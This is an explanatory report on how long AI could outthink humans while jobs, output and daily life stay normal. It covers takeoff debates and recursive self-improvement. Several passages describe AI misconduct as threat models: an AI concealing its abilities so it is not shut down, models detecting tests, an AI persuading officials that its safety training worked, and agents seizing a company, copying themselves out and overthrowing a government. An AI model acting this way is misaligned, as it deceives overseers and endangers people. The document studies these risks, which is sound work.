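# Can AI be smarter than humans while ordinary life stays normal, and for how long?

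## What the question asks and how the gap can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people ordinarily do by thinking. For most of its history it did most of that work worse than a competent adult, but by late 2026 this was no longer true, even in some of the hardest subjects people study. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The American labour market changed little that month. Unemployment was 4.0% and the economy lost 6,000 jobs (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), while the average working week in private firms was 34.4 hours (Money Tracker Daily,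 *Jobs Report*, 2026). In July the economist Noah Smith had written in the newsletter Noahpinion that machines smarter than people were "certainly here", yet people still drove to work, sat in front of a computer, scrolled on their phones and collected their pay.

*The gap* is the period in which AI is demonstrably smarter than humans while ordinary life stays roughly normal. The question is whether such a period can exist, whether it has begun, and how long it can last. Well-informed people give very different answers, partly because they disagree about the world and partly because they mean different things by "smarter", "demonstrably" and "normal". The gap opened decades ago if "smarter" is defined weakly enough, while some definitions of human-level AI rule it out regardless of what happens.

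### What "smarter" can mean

The least demanding reading of "smarter than humans" is that AI beats the experts in some fields. The Riemann proof settles this for part of mathematics. But a chess computer beat the world champion in 1997, and nobody found it strange that ordinary life continued. The kind of field is different in 2026. People used to cite research mathematics as an example of high intelligence, and the models that now do it are general-purpose ones that also write software and draft contracts. It is still a judgement call how many fields AI must lead before "smarter than humans" is a fair description.

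A much higher bar is *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, includes adapting to new situations and learning new skills among those tasks. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, described a version limited to work a person can do remotely from a computer. Such an AI would be better than the best virologists at remote virology tasks, better than the best engineers at software, and so on in every domain. *Superintelligence* is a higher bar still, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

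"Smarter" can also mean that AI does whole jobs unaided. This is usually called *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the thinking work people do, though forecasters draw the line in different places. It may not be easier than beating every top expert, even though most jobs don't need one, because a job combines many tasks, and a worker who is brilliant at nine-tenths of them but helpless at the rest still needs a colleague. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander describes roughly this shortfall in current AI: it can answer questions in quantum physics, which take more intelligence than most office work, but it gets confused, makes things up and has a poor grasp of its own situation.

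This uneven profile, far above people at some tasks and below them at similar ones, is called *jaggedness*. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described leading systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Particular failures like this tend not to last, and Smith's impression is that people lose such advantages almost as quickly as anyone can identify them. Still, as long as the profile is jagged, AI can far exceed the first bar without passing the others. The Riemann proof took months of repeated work in which an expert guided Claude, according to press coverage summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). OpenAI, a rival company, got most of the 377 mathematical results it released in October from a single prompt each, which is much closer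 to unaided work.

Some forecasters prefer a narrower milestone that a company could recognise from the inside, such as the *Automated Coder*. This is AI capable enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Others doubt that any such milestone exists. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen accepts that very powerful AI is coming but sees a continuum with no discrete point. If he is right, the date when the gap opens is a convention, but two forecasters can still compare their estimates of its length if they use the same convention.

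### What outsiders can check

"Demonstrably" means that people outside the company can verify the result, and the Riemann proof is about as good a case as one could ask for. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it on four grounds:

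- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it beforehand.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
- The theorem at the end of the code is the same statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- The proof is valid, according to several checking programs by different people in different programming languages.

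The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. He provides the scripts so that anyone can repeat the check. The people who checked the proof did not have to trust Anthropic or understand the argument. Torres notes that checks of this kind can settle that the theorem is true while mathematicians still don't understand why.

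Few other fields have anything like Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. If an AI had better political judgement than any living minister, it might take years of outcomes to show it, and even then people would argue about whether it had been lucky. So if we count only the abilities an AI can demonstrate, we favour mathematics and software, where results are quick to check, and probably understate what AI can do elsewhere.

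It also leaves out anything laboratories have but have not released. Sarma and colleagues expect a new capability to exist first inside the company that developed it, and they doubt that laboratory tests can settle whether a system has the broad, real-world abilities that matter most. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. A company may believe that its internal model outthinks all its staff, but the gap does not count as open until outsiders can verify this. The recorded date will therefore tend to be later than the date on which AI in fact became smarter.

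### What counts as roughly normal

Ordinary life is easier to measure. Statistical offices already track employment, output and, through time-use surveys, how people spend the day. There are also records of whether public institutions work and whether people are physically safe. The difficulty is deciding how much change would mean life is no longer normal, and the table gives a loose and a strict threshold for each measure.

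| Area | Loose test: life is normal if | Strict test: life is normal only if |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | the share of adults in work stays within the range of the past fifty years | few people have changed their occupation, hours or pay because of AI |
| Output | a rich economy grows by less than about 5% a year and avoids a long slump | growth stays close to its customary 2% or so |
| The day | most adults still spend their weekdays much as they did in 2020 | most people do not rely on AI for everyday tasks |
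| Public institutions | courts sit, schools open, elections happen and payments clear | they do all this without leaning on AI for decisions |
| Physical safety | no AI-related disaster approaches the scale of a war or a pandemic | no rise in deaths or outages is traceable to AI |

The November 2026 figures easily pass the loose employment test, and a full-time worker's weekday still looked normal that year. But many places had failed the strict test of daily life before the end of February. Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, with over half the population using AI in some countries. They thought the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so the strict test gives different results in rich and poor cities.

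Strict tests are also difficult because they must show that AI caused the change. Rainey also reports that the American labour force shrank by a million over the year and that hourly wages rose 3% while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's work bought less than it had a year before. That is a real change in people's lives, but those numbers don't show that AI caused it. Ageing, migration or energy prices could produce the same pattern.

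The loose test seems to fit the word "roughly" better. Life with smartphones would have failed the strict test, yet hardly anybody thinks smartphones ended normal life. The drawback is that the loose test wouldn't detect a change until a great many people had already lost their jobs or something had gone badly wrong.

### Two ways the gap can close

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from first availability to routine use across the economy. If AI spreads far enough, work, income and daily routines change, and the gap closes because life is no longer normal. Sarma and colleagues divide the path into the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the onset of measurable effects on society. This report's question concerns the onset of large effects. A *bottleneck* is a step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole process.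 Bottlenecks can cause delays at any point on the path.

The gap can also close before diffusion is complete, through *world-destabilising AI*, which is AI able to overturn the world's security or political order, either acting on its own or used by people. When this might happen depends heavily on the speed of the *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better.

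Whichever comes first ends the gap. Write $S$ for the date on which AI becomes demonstrably smarter than people, $D$ for the date on which diffusion ends normal life, and $W$ for the date on which world-destabilising AI first exists. The length of the gap is then

$$L = \min(D, W) - S.$$

Forecasters who consider only adoption or only $W$ will tend to overestimate $L$, because either can end the gap. Suppose that when the gap opens, a forecaster gives diffusion an even chance of ending normal life within ten years, and world-destabilising AI an even chance of arriving in the same period. If the two are independent, the gap has only a 25% chance of lasting the decade. They are unlikely to be independent, since better AI would probably hasten both, and the more they move together, the closer that chance gets to its maximum of 50%.

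The formula can also give a negative number, meaning life changes before AI is smarter and there is no gap. Cotra's expectations give a negative number on the demanding reading of "smarter". She thinks AI that beats every expert at remote work will probably arrive in the early 2030s, and that weaker systems will already have made the world look pretty different by then. Alexander, by contrast, expects AI to surpass the top human geniuses before human-level AI has finished spreading.

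Of the gap's two possible endings, diffusion shows up in the statistics, if slowly, but world-destabilising AI may not. It is defined by what a system can do, so a laboratory or a government could have one while shops and schools opened as usual. The gap would then already be over, even though every test in the table still gave a normal result. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that dangerous capabilities can have consequences before anyone deploys them widely. The *point of no return*, the moment after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, is a narrower idea, because world-destabilising AI also includes a perfectly obedient system controlled by a state or a small group.

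### How definitions drive the dispute

In December 2024 the New York Times held a ten-person panel in New York on the future of AI, recorded as DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). The technology columnist Kevin Roose moderated, and the panel included, according to the summit's programme notes, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the investor Sarah Guo. Cotra, who was also on the panel, later told 80,000 Hours that Roose asked whether AGI, meaning AI that can do everything humans can do, was more likely than not by 2030. Seven panellists raised their hands. A few questions later he asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years, and eight thought it would create more. Cotra was in neither group, so if her count is right, at least six of the other nine thought both that AGI was more likely than not by 2030 and that AI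 would create more jobs than it destroyed.

These opinions do not strictly contradict each other. An AI that could do everything in 2030 might need well over five years to spread through the economy, so someone who believes in slow diffusion could defend both. But Cotra remembers that when she pressed the point, the panellists instead backed away from the definition, asking what AGI really means and whether we more or less have it already. She thinks investors have come to use the word for something about as capable as GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, and when a product like that changes little, they conclude that AGI is no great matter. Cotra is a party to this dispute and was speaking from memory, but Smith's remark that AGI is here and the world is much the same clearly fits the pattern she describes.

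Other definitions bias the answer in the opposite direction. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes that some people define AGI by its economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year. A company could earn $100 billion in an ordinary economy. But if AGI means 10% growth, then AGI and normal life can't coexist by definition, regardless of the evidence.

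Survey forecasts can depend heavily on how a milestone is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the "full automation of labor". The RAND review also gives a hypothetical example in which a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be correct, because they are dating different events. Together, their forecasts would imply a gap of about fifteen years, unless world-destabilising AI cut it short.

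Agreeing on what the words mean would settle only some of the dispute. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, said that some thoughtful people who have studied the matter expect AGI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more. He said they have explained their reasons to each other without changing their minds.

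## Would the economy change first? The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano

People who expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful disagree about what the economy will look like just before that happens. The best-known dispute is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, and Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on making AI do what people intend and later headed AI safety at a US government institute. Christiano published his case in February 2018. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through it line by line in a chat channel, and the two argued for several hours. Scott Alexander later summarized the exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

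Yudkowsky and Christiano both think AI could take control of the world away from people, but they disagree about what would happen first. Yudkowsky expects ordinary life to continue until the takeover, while Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the economy before the strongest AI arrived. If Yudkowsky is right, life can stay normal until the day of the takeover even though AI is already smarter than humans, and people watching economic statistics would get no warning.

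### The two predictions

Yudkowsky wrote that he expected "world GDP to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". (GDP, gross domestic product, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year.) In his main scenario, the economy grows about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds.

Christiano offered a test. As Alexander reports it, the world economy will take four years over one of its doublings before it ever manages to double in a single year. He added that an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year doubling. Output that grows at a steady annual rate $g$ doubles in $T$ years when $(1+g)^T = 2$, so

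$$g = 2^{1/T} - 1.$$

A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. At 3% a year, roughly the usual rate for the world economy, doubling takes over 23 years. Christiano was therefore predicting at least four years of growth at about six times the usual rate, followed by even faster growth. He called this a slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's, since the world economy has never doubled in four years.

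Christiano's basic argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so a somewhat weaker AI will exist before an incredibly powerful one. The weaker AI would still have an enormous effect, because companies would use it to make money and armies would use it to gain an advantage. Most technologies have arrived this way, and he named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

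### Why the economy might not notice

Yudkowsky's first reason is that rules and inertia keep useful inventions out of the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he pointed out, but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. He also blames regulation for most of the difficulty with houses and aeroplanes. In his example, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but regulators would not have approved the car until a few years after everyone was dead. The obstacles that slow growth would not slow a catastrophe, because a dangerous AI would act without seeking approval.

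Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines could all still be improved a great deal. Some countries might refuse to build with AI, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. Delay also supports Yudkowsky's argument only if the first deadly AI arrives soon after the first very useful one, which is the point in dispute. If ten years passed between them, many of the permits would have come through.

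Yudkowsky also argues that the decisive system need not be a slightly better version of a profitable one. Christiano had reasoned that if somebody can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that merely transformed the world, and collected the profits. Yudkowsky objected that 95% of the technology often gives far less than 95% of the effect. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off 0.999 others on average but grows without limit if it sets off 1.001, even though engineers could regard the two designs as almost identical. He also pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

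Yudkowsky's favourite example is the chimpanzee, which has most of the machinery of the human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology or science, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused potential. He argued that AI companies constantly select for usefulness, so if a small change would make a product ten times better, they will find it early. Alexander compares evolution here to a firm that makes brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Yudkowsky conceded that AI developers aim at generality in a way evolution did not, but he still thought chimpanzees showed that some design not far from theirs opens up a huge number of skills at once.

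Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee analogy was weak evidence, and that both men could find an analogy for whatever they wanted to prove. On self-improvement he sided with Christiano. Yudkowsky's view seems to require a period in which better AI gives researchers almost no extra help, followed by a sudden jump to AI that needs no researchers. Alexander saw no particular evidence for such a period, and observed that in some laboratories interns already do much of the work while a professor solves the hardest problems.

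The last reason is that a capable AI may hide its abilities. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to destroy humanity. Its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it suspects that it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could kill everyone. It will reach 800 in a year, and its best plan is to pretend to be less able until then, because people might switch it off if they knew how close it was. During that year the economy grows more slowly than the AI's real ability would allow, and afterwards the AI no longer needs to hide.

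Some AI would probably try this before it was good enough to succeed, and get caught. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to hide 95% of its intentions has every reason to wait until it can hide all of them. He also doubted that its developers would react well to an early sign of concealment. They might be pleased that the AI had learned to avoid behaviour they disliked, or they might be alarmed but fail to fix the problem. The scenario is still demanding, because the AI has to hold back through training that rewards it for doing well. If several companies have systems of similar strength, all of those systems have to hold back, or the ones that don't will show what is possible. Concealment would also hide when the gap began, since nobody can demonstrate an ability they can't observe.

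### What the gap looks like on each view

Yudkowsky thinks world-destabilising AI will arrive before diffusion ends normal life ($W$ before $D$, in the notation of the previous section), so the gap lasts for $W - S$. Jobs, output and daily routine can all stay normal throughout, and measuring them doesn't help anyone estimate how much time is left.

In Christiano's 2018 view, $D$ comes first. The gap ends when ordinary life visibly changes, and governments and companies then have some years to see what is happening and respond before anything can overthrow them. A slow takeoff can therefore mean a short gap. Yudkowsky complained that this terminology is misleading, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to come at a later date than he does.

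A reply to the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model of how much visible change there would be. In the model, AI can substitute perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles in a single year roughly when AI output rises from equal to human output to three times human output. The table adds the assumption that human output grows at its usual 3% a year.

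| Years from the point where AI output equals human output | AI output as a share of human output | Growth of total output over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 before | 1% | 4% |
| 3 before | 4% | 6% |
| 2 before | 12% | 11% |
| 1 before | 34% | 24% |
| 0 | 100% | 53% |
| 1 after | 291% | 101% |

Total output slightly more than doubles in the four years before parity, so it meets Christiano's test. But growth is only 4% at the start of those years, which people would attribute to a good year, and it passes the loose 5% threshold for normal life only three years before parity. Most of the doubling happens in the last two years. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI was producing only an eighth as much as people, and the test would fail. So even if the economy does change first, the warning may be short.

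Christiano more or less said this himself. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, but added that the growth might come too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

### Kokotajlo's case against watching GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the four-year test and the focus on growth are both mistakes. He cares about the point of no return, which he defines as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That day could come well before any AI takes over. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but they may depend on different capabilities, and each comes after its own delay. Anyone who uses growth as a warning has to show that the capabilities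 and delays roughly match, and Kokotajlo sees no good reason to think they do.

To speed up the whole economy, AI has to do a vast number of jobs more cheaply than people can, but a political faction might gladly pay a million dollars a day for a single AI that told it how to win. Growth also needs new factories and products, and established firms will resist, whereas a war or a political takeover can be over sooner. An AI might gain power without a war. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, it only has to persuade powerful people that its safety training worked and that the critics are paranoid, which plenty of respected humans will already be telling them. Rival states might also keep their best AI secret, and then it would hardly show up in economic output.

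Kokotajlo also gives a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thinks this was already very hard for anyone else to reverse. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. This shows that a decisive shift of power can come before an economic boom, though Europe's conquests took centuries and Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy.

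Kokotajlo allows that the point of no return might come years after growth takes off. By his account, Christiano was unconvinced and told him that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy one and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. This is a good reply to the point about delays but a weaker one to the point about cost, because a system developed quickly can still be expensive.

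Kokotajlo would look at several things rather than GDP, including whether smaller AI failures have already given people a chance to learn, how alarmed people are, how many AI projects are close to the lead, how much their systems differ, and how strange the world has become. A statistical office would struggle to measure any of these, but they are much more useful to someone worried about a sudden end.

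### The Olympiad bet

The two men spent much of their conversation looking for something to bet on. Alexander explains that this was hard because Christiano expects everything to grow at a steady rate, and Yudkowsky expects the same until we suddenly die. The debate moved some onlookers toward Yudkowsky. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of Christiano's four-year doubling coming first fell by about four points, to 69%. In a small survey with a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer rose from 5 to 7.

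They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of six very hard problems for secondary-school students, and each estimated the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. Christiano first put it below 4%, then raised it to 8% after seeing how often four solved problems had been enough for gold in recent contests. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and Yudkowsky won.

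The result should move people somewhat towards Yudkowsky, but not far. He gave the event twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had thought the two equally good forecasters should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, on this evidence alone. The bet was about how fast AI would improve at mathematics, so it is weak evidence about whether the economy will change before the end. Christiano said at the time that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact. Alexander admitted that he hadn't followed how the bet connected to the larger dispute.

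### Events to late 2026

On output, the world has so far looked more like Yudkowsky's prediction. Sixteen months after the Olympiad result, an AI model had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the American figures for that month showed an ordinary labour market and nothing like 19% annual growth. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Christiano also expects ordinary growth while AI does only a small share of the world's work. In the table, an economy in which AI produces 1% as much as people is almost indistinguishable from one without AI.

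Other developments fit Christiano's view better. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected both investment and revenue to rise into the trillions. Yudkowsky said his own model nearly ruled this out. By 2026 the large technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres, though AI revenue was still far short of trillions. The most capable systems also came from prominent projects rather than neglected ones. Claude, which found the Riemann proof, belongs to a line of commercial products that people also use to write software. Yudkowsky had thought this possible but less likely than the alternative.

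His point about regulation has partly held up. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so regulation did not block them entirely, but the taxis have spread one city at a time.

Christiano himself opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, organises the lectures. Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), a Forbes Australia report, called them a three-year alarm bell in its headline.

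He also put the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a figure near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. That last figure is the closest to an estimate of $W$, since an AI could have the power to overthrow a government without using it.

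None of these figures is a forecast of economic growth, and a probability of takeover doesn't show what the economy will do first, so we can't conclude from them that Christiano has come round to Yudkowsky's view. But we can check whether his old order of events still fits the new dates. For world output to double over the four years to November 2029, after a first year at 3%, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the other three, which is barely imaginable. For it to double over the four years to November 2027, after three ordinary years, it would have to grow by 83% in the last one, which is not a serious possibility. So a takeover early in his three-year window would almost certainly come before the economic transformation he predicted in 2018.

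Christiano may not have changed his mind about how takeoff works. He always gave a fast takeoff a substantial chance, and Kokotajlo recalls him saying in several conversations that if AGI came within ten years, takeoff would probably be fast. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano also treated the lack of accelerating growth as a reason to doubt that AGI was near. He can't be giving that reason much weight now, because growth has not accelerated and he thinks the danger is close. He may have kept the same conditional forecast and come to think that AGI was likely to arrive that soon.

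Christiano still expects it to happen differently from Yudkowsky's unforeseen prototype. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario from the interview, which begins inside a company where AI is already improving AI. A group of the company's AI agents gains effective control of it and copies itself out. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, then overthrow the US government. All of this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months, though Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing is. The early steps need no regulator's approval and no customers. In 2021, Christiano had written that if takeoff did turn out to be fast, AI companies would probably still make up only about 1% of the economy when it happened.

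## The case for a short gap: AI that speeds up AI research

Christiano's scenario begins in a company where AI is already improving AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason for thinking the gap will be short. AI research is thinking work, and people do nearly all of it on computers, so an AI as good as the best researchers could develop its own successor, which would be an even better researcher. After a few rounds, AI might be far beyond any human expert while most hospitals and tax offices were still learning to use a model from two years earlier.

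Faster research could shorten the gap because nothing outside the laboratory has to speed up with it. If a company's research ran ten times as fast as today's, it would make a decade of progress in a year, while schools would complete only one school year. World-destabilising AI ($W$) would then arrive soon after AI became demonstrably smarter than people ($S$), before diffusion ($D$) had time to change much.

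The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. "Unquestionably" was too strong. Discoveries usually get harder as a field advances, so better researchers may not make faster progress.

### When the loop accelerates

The loop accelerates if each round of progress raises research output by more than it raises the difficulty of the next round. Suppose each round raises output by 30% and makes the next round 20% more work. Each round then takes 1.2/1.3, or 92%, of the time of the one before, and after ten rounds, each takes less than half as long as the first. In theory, infinitely many rounds would take only 13 times as long as the first, though physical limits would eventually stop the process. If we swap the two percentages, each round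 takes 8% longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that companies could measure. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in human staff or computing power, and they show that it requires

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

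Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when training a model of a given capability takes less computation. $C$ is the model's capability, and $R$ is the combined research effort of people, AI and experiments. The term $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in capability. The term $r$ is the percentage rise in efficiency that 1% more research effort eventually produces, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Multiplying the three terms gives the percentage rise in efficiency that an initial 1% rise produces by going once round the loop. If the result is more than 1%, progress accelerates.

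Cunningham and colleagues quantify this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. Efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, which makes $r$ about 1. The condition then holds if one extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition holds if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made the company's research at least 15% more productive.

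It probably didn't. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers have reported working about four times as fast with AI. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9% ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$). Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. But 9% is an average over the period, and they expect each point to add more than the last, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

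The 15% threshold is itself uncertain. Estimates of the annual improvement in efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold. If the true figure were tenfold while research inputs tripled, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. But research inputs have probably grown faster than that lately, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is too sensitive to these figures to settle whether the loop is close to accelerating by itself, but it does show which measurements would settle it.

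Progress can also speed up even if the condition isn't met, because companies keep adding staff and chips. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for chips to train better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening at individual companies.

### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can help produce better AI in three ways, which differ mainly in how much physical work they need. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and data, and the new model runs on chips the company already has. In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that do more calculation for the same money, but a factory still has to make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows as well. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people talk a lot about software and too little about the rest of the process, and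 recommended Tom Davidson's essay *Three types of intelligence explosion*.

The software loop would be the fastest and the hardest to see from outside. It could run for months in a few data centres while daily life elsewhere looked the same. Chip production needs mines, power stations and machine tools, so people would notice it, though many of them might already be working in it by then.

Cotra thinks top-expert-dominating AI could close the physical loop "maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years". The AI would at first have no good way to handle objects, but it could direct human workers to build robots, which could then take over running and repairing the chip factories and gathering raw materials. She expects closing the loop to be a goal whether people still control the AI or it has taken over. She also thinks robotics is advancing quickly because of large models and a lot of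 data, just as other AI is.

This rests on an argument from economic history. Cotra estimates that the economy grew perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, compared with about 2% in rich countries today. One explanation for the speedup is that more people had more ideas, some of which increased food production, and the extra food supported more people. If AI and robots can do everything needed to make more AI and robots, a similar loop could run again without the delay of children growing up.

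Cotra says she is very uncertain how hard the physical part will be, and the year or two is the weakest step in the argument. A leading chip factory takes years to build today, and its machines depend on several layers of suppliers. Superhuman planning would remove many delays, but construction would still take time. The case for a short gap doesn't depend on this step, though, because an AI could become able to overturn the world's political order through the software loop alone. Closing the physical loop would matter more for what it could do afterwards.

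### The AI Futures Model

The most developed attempt to put dates on the software loop comes from Kokotajlo's forecasting group. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI automates AI research, and it marks the path with these milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace an AI project's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Automate AI software research completely, with judgement equal to the best human researcher's |
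| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it develops *research taste*, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches whatever limits there are to intelligence.

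Once coding takes little effort, researchers (human or AI) can write programs for far more experiments than the company's chips can run, so even faster coding adds little. Research taste matters so much because it still helps at that point, by getting more out of each experiment. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, taste improves quickly enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last, even without extra chips. In other simulations, this acceleration stops before superintelligence, and further progress requires more computing power.

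The last two milestones cover every field of thinking work, but the model mainly simulates progress in AI research. AI Futures Project calls its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". That translation matters a lot, because an AI that is superhuman only at AI research would not meet the bar of beating top experts in every field.

The group revised the model in August 2026. The earlier version predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Nobody knows how long those tasks must be before AI could replace a whole coding staff, and forecasters disagree about whether the trend should get steeper. The revision therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that seems right for a company with an Automated Coder. That revenue has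 risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other extrapolates how much AI speeds up the company's coders. Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the speed-up method gets the most weight.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer, and this made him somewhat more confident. He chose the inputs before seeing the results. But each method needs a guess about what level corresponds to the Automated Coder, and he made all the guesses with the same general outlook, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if three strangers had made them. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

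The speed-up method has a simple version that anyone can work through. Let $u$ be the present speed-up, $U$ the speed-up at which the Automated Coder arrives, and $T$ the time in which the speed-up minus one doubles. The method subtracts one because a speed-up of 1x means AI isn't helping at all. The waiting time is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

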